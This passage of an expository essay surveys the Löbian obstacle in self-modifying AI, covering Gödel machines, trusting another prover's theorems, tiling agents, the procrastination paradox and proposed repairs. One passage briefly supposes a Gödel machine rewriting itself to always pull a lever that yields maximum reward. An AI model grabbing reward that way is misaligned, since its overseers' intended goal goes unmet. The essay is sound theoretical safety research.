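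The test for checkers is also very easy to pass, since a checker that rejects every proof passes it. In a message quoted by the list member Paul Fidika, Yudkowsky admitted that it was unclear how the machine could judge one admissible checker to be better than another. He also considered giving the machine stronger axioms. Theory-0 is the original set of axioms, and Theory-1 adds the assumption that Theory-0 is consistent. If a Theory-1 machine wrote a prover that it could prove consistent, that prover would use only Theory-0 and could not approve any further rewrites.

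Yudkowsky would not have accepted the repair for a real seed AI. He wanted an AI that could weigh classical against intuitionistic mathematics, which doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false. Under his test, a machine with classical rules could switch to intuitionistic ones, because they prove fewer theorems of arithmetic, but it could never switch back. The machine also couldn't use the test to decide whether switching was a good idea. In 2001 Yudkowsky had already insisted that a seed AI must be "consistent under reflection." A machine with a permanent test for checkers could conclude that the test was a mistake and have no way to remove it.

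Wei Dai thought the machine did not need a second test, because the designer could choose axioms under which the only way to prove that a new checker raises expected utility is to prove that it accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, but faster. He conceded that such a machine would miss many improvements and could not fix mistakes in its axioms, such as a carelessly defined utility function.

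Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do this. He could imagine a proof that a shortcut always gives the same answer as a full calculation. Alpha-beta search, for example, skips parts of a game tree but chooses the same move as a full search. He had never seen a formal system that could prove that a shortcut that only sometimes works is *probably* useful, or one that could prove such things about a theorem prover.

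Schmidhuber has since replied to the first part of this in an interview with Serious Science. He said that a designer can use axioms to define utility as an expected value, and that machine-learning researchers routinely prove theorems about expected rewards in random environments, so a machine with a general theorem prover can do the same. This seems a fair answer for a robot looking for fuel, but it doesn't explain how the machine can assign a value to proofs that its own checker will accept in the future.

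Wei Dai's axiom could also bring back the original problem. Suppose the axioms describe the machine in enough detail to work out what happens after each rewrite. If they also state that a faster checker always raises utility, they may imply that the checker will never approve certain harmful rewrites, which would be a form of the self-trust implication.

### Doubt and testing

Michael Roy Ames, replying to Yudkowsky on 19 October, questioned the demand for proof. He observed that people accept a reasonable level of doubt when they make decisions, and suggested that a designer could let an AI accept some too, however small. He also argued that a system in contact with the real world can easily escape the Santa Claus paradox by checking outside itself.

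The suggestion about doubt fits the argument for self-trust, which requires only that the machine's proofs be good evidence. But it solves the problem by giving up the Gödel machine's central rule, and Ames didn't say how the machine should calculate with its doubts. Suppose the robot tests a new checker on 10,000 proofs and finds no errors. It can record the results as theorems, but they don't imply that the checker will be right next time, so the robot still can't switch under Schmidhuber's rule. To let it switch, a designer has to replace the rule with one that accepts test results, as the later Darwin Gödel Machine does.

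The claim about the Santa Claus paradox is less convincing. If the robot's axioms include the self-trust implication for every P, looking up the chimney won't stop it from proving that Santa Claus exists. The robot will then have two conflicting theorems and need a rule for deciding which to give up.

Goertzel was willing to let an AI hold contradictory beliefs. He suggested that chance or contact with the world could put it in states of mind nobody could predict from its initial axioms, and admitted that this carried obvious risks. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI should be able to survive a contradiction without concluding everything from it. If a person comes to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, it doesn't seem to follow that Gertrude Stein is Queen of England. But he thought that a contradiction always indicates a mistake. Tolerating contradictions would limit the damage from a bad self-trust axiom,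 but it wouldn't give the robot a reason to adopt a new checker.

Fidika thought the real obstacle was complexity. A string of bits is random if no program shorter than the string can print it. If an AI is asked for the first random string of length n, and n is much larger than the AI's own program, the AI must fail. The AI's program and the request together are a short description of whatever it prints, so the string isn't random. Fidika concluded that an AI can't overcome this limit by rewriting itself and has to draw on its environment. The limit is real, but it applies to every program. A faster checker with the same axioms needn't be more complex than the old one, so the limit doesn't explain why the robot can't adopt it.

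### Copying the decision rule

Yudkowsky was still presenting the problem in 2011, in a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Participants in *AI reflection problem* found Wei Dai's original reply, and some wondered why Yudkowsky was still talking about the problem seven years later. One of them wrote Wei Dai's condition as a formula:

A₁ ⊢ ∀P. (A₁ ⊢ P) ↔ (A₂ ⊢ P)

Here A₁ is the current system, A₂ is the new one, and ⊢ means "proves". The formula says that A₁ proves that the two systems have the same theorems. If A₂ is a copy of A₁, this is trivially true. Yudkowsky's condition has P itself on the right:

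A₁ ⊢ ∀P. (A₂ ⊢ P) → P

If A₂ is a copy of A₁, this is the self-trust implication for every P.

Another participant objected that Wei Dai's solution fails because the AI would have to choose actions that are good if its own system is consistent. It could then copy its theorem prover, but not the decision rule that allowed this.

Let C be the statement that the robot's axioms are consistent. Suppose the robot can't prove that a faster checker is useful but can prove "if C, then a faster checker is useful". If the designer added a rule that lets the robot act on proofs of this form, it would install the faster checker. Now suppose the replacement software also contains the new rule. The robot has to show that the rewrites which pass the rule will be good ones, so it needs to know that whatever follows from its axioms together with C is true. Assuming C isn't enough, because the axioms together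 with C form another proof system, and Löb's theorem applies to that system too. The robot would need a stronger assumption to approve the rule, and a still stronger one to approve a rule based on that assumption.

This is a serious objection to Wei Dai's condition if the machine has to justify the condition by its own standard. A designer can avoid the objection by building the condition in permanently, but that is the same as Yudkowsky's separate test for checkers. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, a later LessWrong post, poses the more general problem of how a program could use ordinary reasoning to recognize an indefinitely long series of variants of itself as safe.

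One participant in 2011 asked why consistency should matter, since a rewrite is good if its expected consequences are valuable. The reply was that the machine can't calculate those consequences without predicting its own future actions, which depend on what its checker will accept. The Gödel machine can assign probabilities to states of its environment but not to mathematical statements, so it needs either a proof that the new system is consistent or some way to estimate how likely this is. For the same reason, it couldn't even tentatively justify using RSA encryption without a proof that nobody can break it.

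The participant who made the RSA point also noticed that comparing the new design with the old one avoids some of the difficulties but leaves the machine with odd preferences. It might be willing to turn into a certain agent through its self-improvement procedure, yet unwilling to let the same agent replace it in any other way.

Another participant doubted that a Gödel machine would ever rewrite itself. It would in simple cases, such as when it can pull a lever that gives it the maximum reward. The machine can then easily prove that nothing beats software that always pulls the lever. That software contains no prover for the machine to trust, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule out every rewrite. In harder cases, the best strategy might be uncomputable, or the machine's axioms might be too weak to prove that it is best, and the participant saw no reason why the proof search should ever end.

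The participant thought that the first rewrite would probably jump straight to the best strategy, because it has to beat waiting for anything better. This doesn't follow if the replacement keeps searching, since it can still find better strategies later. But to prove that such a replacement is useful, the machine has to judge what its prover will later accept, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky raised.

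### A prover that never changes

The same discussion produced the two-layer design, in which a fixed outer program rewrites an inner one. The outer program, M, contains a utility function and a prior (its initial probabilities for how the world might be). The inner program, O, at first does nothing. M works through all possible proofs and replaces O with another program whenever it proves that the other program would achieve a higher expected utility. It stops if it proves that the current O is the best possible.

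The participant who proposed this expected M to find many easy ways to speed up O without running into Löb's theorem.

That is plausible when O is something like a route planner for the robot, because M can prove facts about the routes directly. But suppose M is evaluating a new version of O that searches for proofs with M's own axioms and uses them to rewrite itself. To show that those later rewrites will be good, M would naturally rely on its axioms proving only true statements, which it can't prove in general. M could more easily approve a version of O that uses weaker axioms.

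The two-layer design also gives up what Schmidhuber considered the Gödel machine's main advantage, the ability to modify its own theorem prover. He argued that two earlier designs by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which can't modify their theorem provers, can never escape the constant factors that slow them down, typically far larger than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. M's own search would have the same problem.

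*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) returns to agents very similar to Gödel machines. These agents approve a rewrite only if they can prove that it is safe in a certain sense. Fallenstein and Soares expect an advanced AI to modify itself regularly while leaving most of its architecture alone. They show that, under certain assumptions about the outside world, their agent can justify such minor modifications.

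## A theorem shown on another machine's display

An AI can run into Löb's theorem without rewriting its own code. Benja Fallenstein described a simple case in *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, which appeared on LessWrong during a MIRI workshop in December 2013. An AI that does its mathematics in Peano arithmetic (PA) comes across an automated theorem prover. After examining it carefully, the AI establishes that the prover also uses PA and displays a statement only after formally proving it. The prover then displays a lemma without its proof. The lemma would be very useful to the AI, but can the AI use it?

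Suppose this is the AI at the pumping station, which opens a valve only after proving that doing so is safe. Let A be the lemma, and let Safe be the sentence "It is safe to open the valve." The AI can reason as follows:

1. A → Safe. The AI proved this earlier.
2. □(A → Safe). By necessitation, line 1 has a proof.
3. □A. The lemma is on the display, so the prover has a proof of it.
4. □Safe. By distribution, lines 2 and 3 imply that Safe has a proof.

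The AI needs a proof of Safe, and line 4 only shows that one exists. It could finish if it had □A → A, the self-trust implication for the lemma A. PA proves this implication here because it proves A. But Löb's construction turns any proof of □A → A into a proof of A with little extra work, so the AI can't expect to prove the implication much more easily than the lemma.

This looks irrational, because the AI would have accepted the lemma if it had found the same proof itself. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine M that builds an assistant to prove theorems in M's own proof system. When the assistant reports a theorem, M has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows how the check will turn out. M can get stuck even without an assistant. It might have a short proof that a certain program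 would print a proof of Safe, but the printed proof would be too long for M ever to read.

*Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic*, by Vanessa Kosoy, has a similar example with an AI called Lucy and another agent called Kurt. Lucy learns that Kurt uses the same formal system and has proved a theorem, but doesn't see the proof. Lucy ought to be about as sure of the theorem as of these facts about Kurt, yet it can't conclude that the theorem is true. Kosoy didn't want to solve this with a special rule for agents, because "agent" would be hard to define and Lucy should reason about Kurt in the same way as about everything else.

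Such an AI can use a theorem if it has the proof, but not if it has only a report that a proof exists. Yudkowsky's complaint, that the AI treats proofs differently depending on whether it checked them itself, doesn't quite capture this. A commenter on Fallenstein's post imagined an AI that runs on a laptop, proves X, saves the note "a proof of X exists" and restarts. If it didn't save the proof, the AI can no longer use X, even though it did the reasoning itself.

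### Having a proof and knowing that one exists

If the prover prints its proof, the problem disappears, because PA can validate any single proof. Here PA uses explicit reflection, the principle that (t is a proof of P) → P for a particular text t. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov 2026) traces it to a suggestion Gödel made in 1938, which Artemov and Strassen independently proved in 1992.

The self-trust implication □P → P replaces the particular t with "some number". This matters because PA's axioms are true of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also of larger structures with extra elements that come after all the ordinary numbers. If PA is consistent, then in some of these structures an extra element satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 1 = 2", although it doesn't correspond to any proof that someone could write down. *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs* (Nogina,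 2014) gives this as the reason why □P → P isn't provable in general. PA proves only what is true in every structure that satisfies its axioms, and in the structures with such an element, □P → P is false when P is 1 = 2.

The proof behind the displayed theorem is an ordinary text, since the prover had room to store it. The AI could use the size of the prover's memory as a limit on the proof's length. But showing that all proofs up to a limit are reliable takes more work as the limit grows.

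Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, argues that PA can verify its own consistency. He describes a program that takes any text D and outputs a PA proof that D is not a proof of 0 = 1. PA has no formula for truth in general, but it has one for sentences up to any fixed complexity. So the program finds the most complex sentence in D and uses a truth formula that covers it to show that every line of D is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, it isn't among the lines. PA also proves that the program always succeeds. Artemov distinguishes this from a single PA proof that no D is a proof of 0 = 1, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

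In Artemov's view, the result removes a supposed logical barrier to AI that verifies itself. The result doesn't help the AI at the display, because the program needs D as input and the AI doesn't have D. Weaver presents a very similar fact as a difficulty for agents: PA can prove that every instance of a statement is provable without being able to prove the general statement. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends Artemov's method to other theories, including the set theory ZF, and finds the same limit there.

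The AI may have a proof t of □A without having a proof of A. Nogina shows that PA also proves "if t is a proof of □A, then A" for each t. So the AI could get from t to A, but this may not save any work. Parikh's rule, which infers P from a proof of □P, adds no theorems to PA. But Henk and Pakhomov (2016), in *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic*, note that it makes the proofs of some theorems much shorter. For such a theorem A, t can be short even though every ordinary proof of A is very long. Any proof of Nogina's implication must then be very long too, since combining it with a check of t gives an ordinary proof of A.

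A designer could add Parikh's rule to the AI's system, which would let the AI go from □A to A and use the lemma. But if the prover also has the rule, the display shows only that A is provable in PA *with the rule*, and PA can't prove that this is equivalent to being provable in PA. Kosoy considered adding a second rule to cover proofs that use the first, then a third, and so on. Even with infinitely many rules, the enlarged system has its own notion of provability, which none of the rules covers.

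### Acting without the lemma

Weaver's simplest proposal keeps PA unchanged and changes the condition for acting. The AI may open the valve once it has proved Safe, □Safe, □□Safe, or any longer sentence of this form. Line 4 now meets that condition. If PA is sound, this is no more dangerous than acting on a proof of Safe, because a proof of □Safe means that a proof of Safe really exists. M can also act on its short proof that the unreadably long proof exists.

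Fallenstein and Yudkowsky were both sceptical when they heard this. They imagined a second prover that displays A when it has proved A, or □A, or □□A, and so on. This prover applies the same standard to lemmas as the AI applies to actions. But when A appears on the display, the AI can infer only that A is provable, or provably provable, and so on. To open the valve, the AI must prove a sentence with a definite number of boxes, and it can't determine that number from the display.

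A prover of this kind is no stranger than one that uses Parikh's rule. *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018) explains that a statement's being provable with Parikh's rule amounts to its being provably provable some unspecified number of times.

If the second prover displayed the number, or an upper limit on it, along with A, the AI could use the lemma. An upper limit is enough because □A implies □□A by inner necessitation, so the AI can add boxes until it reaches the limit.

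Weaver credits Cameron Freer with a further objection to his proposal. Suppose the AI proves "Safe or □Safe" but can't prove either half. If PA is sound, the valve is safe in both cases, but the AI still isn't allowed to open it. Weaver's more elaborate solution adds a predicate "assertible", which applies to a sentence when there is a perfect rational justification for it. The enlarged system proves that all its theorems are assertible, but it has no general principle that assertible sentences are true, because that would bring back the contradiction.

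### The thesis advisor's theorem

Fallenstein also told a story to suggest that the AI might be right to refuse the lemma when it doesn't know the number. A young mathematician tells you about a surprising theorem. When you ask for the proof, she says she heard the theorem from her thesis advisor, who uses the same system of reasoning as she does and states a theorem only after checking its proof. The advisor's proof was that she had heard it from *her* advisor, and so on. Their world has an infinite past, so the chain of advisors never ends. Each mathematician claims to have proved the theorem because she has established that the previous one reasons correctly, but nobody has ever derived it from the axioms.

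The theorem could just as well be 0 = 1.

In the display example, the refusal seems pedantic because we know that the prover has an ordinary proof. The parable shows what else the AI would have to accept if it had □P → P for every P. Fallenstein illustrated this with PA*, which consists of PA and the axiom "if PA* proves P, then P" for every P. If the advisors use PA*, each step in the chain is legitimate. Löb's theorem shows that PA* is inconsistent, and Fallenstein thought one could turn the story itself into a proof of this.

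Fallenstein expected that Yudkowsky might reply that endless chains occur only in infinite worlds, which cause many other problems. But PA can express reasoning about infinite worlds whether or not we live in one. If a rule for trusting proofs fails in such a world, the failure can lead to an ordinary finite proof of a contradiction.

Fallenstein concluded that any solution must guarantee a finite number of links between the AI and someone who actually proved the theorem. Something has to decrease along the chain. It could be the strength of the proof system, with each advisor using a weaker system than the student, but then no one could rely on an equal. If the number on the display decreases instead, every prover can use PA. A prover that relies on another display showing 1584 must itself show at least 1585. Anyone who follows the chain back from a display showing 1585 will find the original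 proof within 1585 steps.

Fallenstein was fairly sure that a chain of sound systems has to end, but had no formal proof. The answer depends on how much each system proves about the next. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if each theory in an endless chain proves the next is sound, all the theories are false of the ordinary numbers. They can still all be consistent, as in a chain due to the logician Albert Visser that Łełyk and Walsh (2025) reproduce in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*.

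An endless chain of theories can be sound if each need only prove that the next is consistent, and Fallenstein (2013) constructs one in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*. Consistency is enough for some lemmas. For example, if a consistent theory containing PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true, because PA could verify any counterexample by calculation. But many useful lemmas aren't of this form, and for those the AI needs something stronger than consistency.

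### Objections from readers

One commenter thought the whole problem was that "you can't be sure that you are not insane." A reader of Kosoy's essay made the same point and asked why Lucy couldn't assume it was sane, as humans do. Kosoy answered that a formal logic can't make this assumption because of Löb's theorem. Lucy can act on its own proofs without the assumption, but needs it when reasoning about another agent like itself.

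Kosoy's answer seems right. The AI at the pumping station already acts on its own proofs without certifying its sanity, and extending the same confidence to the prover would be enough. Human mathematicians can't certify their own sanity either, but they use their colleagues' theorems all the time.

The same commenter proposed a different chain of advisors. The first advisor proves theorems in some formal system, and each later one has an axiom that the previous advisor's theorems are true. This repeats the safe step of adding "if PA proves P, then P" to PA, so it doesn't cover a prover that uses the AI's own system. It also doesn't allow two machines to use each other's displays. As Łełyk and Walsh explain, if two theories each prove that the other is consistent, the first can combine these proofs into a proof of its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. The commenter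 accepted that the method fails for an AI that must trust an unlimited series of successors.

Another reader suggested that a chain of trust should supply proofs on demand, and that somebody should ask for one every N steps or so. This would expose the advisors, who have no proof to show. Occasional checks alone don't meet the AI's standard, because they give it no proof of the lemmas that nobody checked. But if the checks are guaranteed and not just likely, the AI can know that no lemma ever travels more than N steps from someone who has seen its proof. It then has an upper limit on the number of boxes and can open the valve under Weaver's rule.

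Another objection was that any real prover sometimes makes mistakes, and even a tiny chance of error would invalidate both the problem and Weaver's solution. Fallenstein agreed that a real AI would have to reason with probabilities, and that the problem might then disappear. But nobody yet had a good theory of probabilities for mathematical statements. Fallenstein also expected that an AI would still use deductive logic to reason about another AI's source code, and would use probabilities for questions such as whether the hardware runs that code correctly.

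A faulty display makes the AI less sure of □A, but it doesn't help the AI infer A from □A. Even with perfect hardware, the AI could not get past line 4. Allowing for error helps only if the AI can also treat □A as strong evidence for A, and PA cannot express that.

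## An agent that builds a successor with its own axioms

An AI that builds a successor has to approve everything the successor will later prove and act on, whereas the AI at the display needed only one lemma from another machine. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff modelled this situation in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents. The name comes from floor tiles, because the design repeats as each agent approves building another agent much like itself, with the same goal.

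### The model

An agent in the model has a goal G and a proof system T. It takes an action b only if it has found a proof in T of

b → G

which means "if I take action b, my goal will be met". Building another agent is one of the possible actions and has to pass the same test. An agent that rewrites its own program is, in effect, building a successor and handing over to it.

Suppose the AI at the pumping station runs on an old computer and can build a new controller on a faster one. Its goal is to keep the pressure from ever exceeding the limit. The new controller will use the same axioms and will also take an action only after proving that it serves this goal. The AI may build the controller only after proving that the pressure will never exceed the limit as a result of doing so.

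In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the LessWrong post that announced the paper, Yudkowsky argued that the risk of catastrophe should not build up with every rewrite, though he did not think proofs would make an AI perfectly safe. Suppose an AI tests its rewrites on sample problems, and each rewrite still has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting its goal. After 10,000 rewrites, the chance that the goal has survived is about one in 22,000. Proofs avoid this accumulation of risk because, if the axioms are true, every theorem proved from them is also true, however many there are.

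### Approving a successor without predicting it

The new controller will find proofs that the old AI would take too long to find, so the old AI can't check each of the controller's actions in advance. Under the Vingean principle, an agent should approve a successor without predicting each of its actions. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that authors can't realistically portray a mind much more intelligent than their own.

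*Vingean reflection* illustrates the principle with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games. From this they concluded that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively towards that goal.

In the tiling model, the principle restricts the form of the proof: the agent may mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers such as "for every" and "there is". The agent can reason that "for every action b, if the new controller takes b, then the pressure stays below the limit", but it can't rely on a premise such as "the new controller will open valve 3 at noon".

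### The Löbian obstacle

The AI would try to justify building the new controller as follows. Let b stand for "the new controller takes action b", and let □ mean "provable in T", where T is the system both machines use.

1. If the AI builds the new controller, there is some action b that the new controller takes. Doing nothing counts as an action.
2. For every b, if the new controller takes b, then □(b → G). The AI can see this from the new controller's program.
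3. **For every b, □(b → G) → (b → G).** If the new controller can prove that an action serves the goal, it does.
4. For every b, if the new controller takes b, then G. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. If the AI builds the new controller, then G. This follows from lines 1 and 4.

Line 3 is the self-trust implication for sentences of the form b → G. By Löb's theorem, T proves it for a given action only if T already proves b → G for that action. The AI would therefore need to prove b → G in advance for every action available to the new controller, including "open every valve at once". It could do this for the dangerous actions by proving that the new controller will never take them, but it would then have to predict the new controller's behaviour.

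Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. The AI would have accepted the same proofs if it had found them itself, as with the lemma on the display.

### Three generations

The argument works if the successor uses a weaker system than the agent's. T₀ is PA with some vocabulary and axioms for the pumping station. T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P" for every P. T₂ is T₁ plus the axiom "if T₁ proves P, then P" for every P.

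The first controller uses T₂ and considers building a second one that uses T₁. Line 3 now reads "if T₁ proves b → G, then b → G", which is an axiom of T₂, so the first controller can complete the proof and build the second.

If the second controller later builds a third that uses T₀, it needs "if T₀ proves b → G, then b → G", which is an axiom of T₁. Building the third is one of the second controller's actions, and the first controller has already approved all of those, so it didn't have to foresee the third.

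The third controller can still open valves, but it can't move an exact copy of itself to a better computer. The copy would use T₀, and T₀ has no axiom stating that what T₀ proves is true. The controller could instead build a successor with a weaker system that T₀ can prove sound, such as a version of PA that restricts induction to simpler formulas. Each later generation would need a still weaker system.

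Fallenstein and Soares describe the same method with ZFC as the bottom system. An agent that starts with T₇ can rewrite itself seven times. They did not find this particularly satisfactory, though a designer could start with a much higher subscript. A program can specify a subscript of 10¹⁰⁰ in a few characters, and a single standard assumption of set theory implies that all the systems are consistent. A machine that eventually wears out would probably never need more rewrites than that. Oddly, the agent still can't trust a reasoner as strong as itself, though it can completely trust a slightly weaker one.

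### A sequence with no last system

Perhaps the numbering could run the other way, so that an agent never runs out of successors it can trust. Let each Tₙ consist of PA and the axiom "if Tₙ₊₁ proves P, then P" for every P. Exactly one sequence of theories fits this kind of scheme, although the definition looks circular because each system depends on the next and there is no last one to start from. Stiennon wrote up the proof, by Will Sawin and Fallenstein, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*.

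In this simple version, all the systems are inconsistent. Let Q be the sentence "at least one system in the sequence is consistent". Each system proves that the next is consistent, so each system proves Q, and PA can prove this from the definition. Now consider PA + Q, which is PA with Q added as an axiom. It proves that some Tₘ is consistent, and that Tₘ contains PA and proves Q, so it proves that PA + Q is consistent. Since PA + Q proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Every Tₙ contains PA and proves Q, so every Tₙ is inconsistent too.

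Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a subtler sequence of theories that avoids the contradiction while each theory still proves the next one sound. But Fallenstein points out that these theories are unsound, as are those in every endless chain of this kind, so an agent that used them could act on false statements.

### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that it presses a certain button at some time. The agent doesn't care when. At each time step, it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step. The agent reasons:

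- Suppose I don't press the button now.
- At the next step, either I will press it, or I will have found a proof that I'll press it later even if I wait again.
- Either way, I will press the button eventually, so I can wait now.

The agent waits. At the next step it reasons the same way and waits again, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

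The mistake is in the second line, where the agent treats its later self's proof that the button will be pressed as a guarantee. That proof relies on a still later self in the same way. As with the endless chain of thesis advisors, nothing supports the chain as a whole, even though each link is in order.

An agent that uses ZFC without a self-trust axiom can't complete this argument, so it can't justify waiting, and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way the procrastination paradox is solved in ZFC. Any repair that lets an agent trust its successors has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

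The paradox also shows why an endless sequence in which each theory proves the next sound must contain false theorems. Suppose each agent in an endless line uses one of the theories, and presses the button unless it can prove that building the next agent will get the button pressed. Every agent finds such a proof, so nobody presses the button and the conclusion of every proof is false. The theories can still be consistent, because they can hold in a structure with extra numbers after the ordinary ones, where an agent can press the button at an extra time step that doesn't exist in reality.

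The procrastination paradox doesn't require an infinite future. An agent that merely believes there will always be another time step will wait until its hardware breaks. A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* found the paradox hard to take seriously because many ways of reasoning fail on infinite decision problems and infinite situations seemed unlikely. A deadline of noon would help, because an agent running at the last moment before noon can't leave the job to a successor, but many goals have no natural deadline.

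### When the goal is that nothing goes wrong

An agent that wants to avoid harm needs less trust in its successor than one that wants to get something done. Its goal might be to keep the pressure below the limit at every time step or, in Fallenstein's example, "do not destroy the world". If the statement that such a goal is always met is false, a finite calculation can verify the counterexample, as with Goldbach's conjecture. This assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the world up to any given step.

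Suppose the new controller proves b → G and takes action b, but the pressure exceeds the limit at step 900. The controller's system can prove both b and not-G by calculation. It has also proved b → G, so it is inconsistent. Therefore, if the new controller's system is consistent, none of the actions it proves safe will cause harm.

PA can follow this argument. The old AI can therefore approve the new controller if it can prove that the new controller's system is consistent, without proving that it is sound. By Gödel's theorem, this can't be the AI's own system, but it can belong to an endless sequence. In the sequence that Fallenstein constructed with Paul Christiano, Tₙ is PA with one extra axiom:

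If n does not code a ZFC proof of a contradiction, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

An agent that uses T₅ can check by calculation that the number 5 doesn't code such a proof, and conclude that T₆ is consistent. Its successor checks the number 6, and so on. PA can do each check separately but can't prove that all of them will succeed, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent. This limitation is essential because, if PA could prove that every system in the sequence proves the next consistent, the argument about Q would show that they are all inconsistent.

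To see that the systems are consistent, suppose first that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest n that codes a ZFC proof of a contradiction. The condition in Tₙ's extra axiom is false, so Tₙ proves the same theorems as PA. Tₙ₋₁ is then equivalent to PA with the axiom "PA is consistent", Tₙ₋₂ adds the consistency of that system, and so on down to T₀. ZFC proves that such a tower is consistent. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent", or equivalently, "if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent".

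If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove this by calculation and would then prove its own consistency, so ZFC would be inconsistent too. Therefore, if ZFC is consistent, so is T₀. The later systems are also consistent, because an inconsistency in Tₙ₊₁ would produce one in Tₙ. This makes every extra axiom true, so the systems are also sound.

An agent that uses T₀ can therefore start an unlimited series of successors. Each system proves slightly less than the one before, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ can't prove its own consistency. But Fallenstein shows that from some point on, all the systems have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a system's strength. By that measure, the successors don't get steadily weaker, unlike those in the three-generation example.

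The method works only because the goal is to avoid something. The agent with the button needs to know that its successor's proofs of "the button will be pressed" are true, and a consistent system can prove that sentence even if it is false. Łełyk and Walsh report a limit on strengthening the method with 2-consistency, a stronger condition than consistency that also excludes some false theorems. No program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent.

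### Doing at least as well as a fallback

Most agents have goals other than avoiding a particular harm or pressing a particular button. Fallenstein and Soares wanted their agents to maximize expected utility. Each agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a clever program called the suggester that the designer doesn't fully trust. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent takes the action if the proof is valid and otherwise follows the fallback.

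If the proof system is sound, such an agent always does at least as well as its fallback. That is why a designer would build one, and the agent ought to be able to build a successor for the same reason. But to do so, the agent must prove that whatever its successor's system proves is true. If both use the same system, Löb's theorem implies that the system also proves that every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst of all policies.

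Fallenstein and Soares avoided this by turning the comparison of utilities into a statement that nothing goes wrong. Suppose the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 each day, and each day's reward counts half as much as the previous day's, so the total is at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If a new action earns nothing on the first day, it can earn at most 1 from then on. If the fallback earns the full reward on the first two days, it has already earned 1.5, so two days are enough to show that the new action is worse.

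The same holds for any action worse than the fallback. At some point, even perfect rewards from then on couldn't bring its total up to what the fallback would have earned by then. "This action is at least as good as the fallback" therefore means "there is no such point". This claim has the same form as "the pressure never exceeds the limit", provided a program can calculate the expected rewards and discounts exactly. The agent can then use the endless sequence and needs to know only that its successor's system is consistent.

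This is a considerable improvement because it covers agents that want to achieve things. But it relies on discounting, which makes the distant future count for almost nothing. The agent with the button values a press in a million years as much as a press today, so the method doesn't apply to it.

The method doesn't carry over to Gödel machines either. A Gödel machine's fallback is to keep running as a Gödel machine. It can't rule out that its proof system is inconsistent, in which case the machine might accept any rewrite, including, by luck, the best possible one. The machine therefore can't prove that a particular rewrite would do better than its fallback. Fallenstein and Soares leave this problem open and think their own agents also lack a fully satisfying solution.

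### Safe for an unspecified number of steps

Another repair in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same system. The idea came from Fallenstein. One way to set it up is to add to the system a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified number, and the following axiom for every statement P about κ:

If κ > 0 and this system proves P(κ), then P(κ − 1).

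The system is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the axiom adds nothing, so the theorems are true. If κ is 1, the axiom is the claim that the theorems are true when κ is 0, which we have just shown, so the theorems are again true. The case of 2 follows from the case of 1, and so on.

The pumping station's AI now acts only after proving that the pressure will stay below the limit for the next κ steps. Suppose it considers building a controller with the same system and the same test. If κ is 0, the AI has nothing to prove. Otherwise, the new controller will act only on a proof that its action is safe for κ steps, so by the axiom, the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Building the controller takes one step, so if that step is safe, the whole plan is safe for κ steps and the AI can go ahead.

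The AI's proof works for every value of κ, so someone reasoning from outside the system can conclude that the pressure will always stay below the limit, though the AI itself hasn't proved this.

Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the system can't prove that κ is greater than 0. For a sentence P that doesn't mention κ, the axiom gives only "if κ > 0, then □P → P". If a designer added "κ > 0" as an axiom, the system could prove □P → P for every such sentence and, by Löb's theorem, would be inconsistent.

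The test also prevents procrastination. To wait, the agent with the button would have to prove that the button will be pressed within κ steps. This has to hold when κ is 0, so the agent must press the button immediately, even when it would be sensible to leave the job to a better-placed successor.

### Weaver's assertible goals

Weaver thought that the infinite constructions in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper were clever but had "a nonstandard flavor", and that this was probably unavoidable. The simplest alternative is to let the successor prove theorems without acting on them, which makes it an assistant, like the prover with the display. Weaver's predicate "assertible", which applies to sentences that have a perfect rational justification, already covers this case. But an AI that can only build assistants can't replace the part of itself that acts.

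Weaver's system proves in three steps that all its own theorems are assertible:

1. One axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible.
2. That axiom is also assertible, because any sentence implies its own assertibility.
3. If A and A → B are assertible, so is B, so assertibility passes from line to line through any proof.

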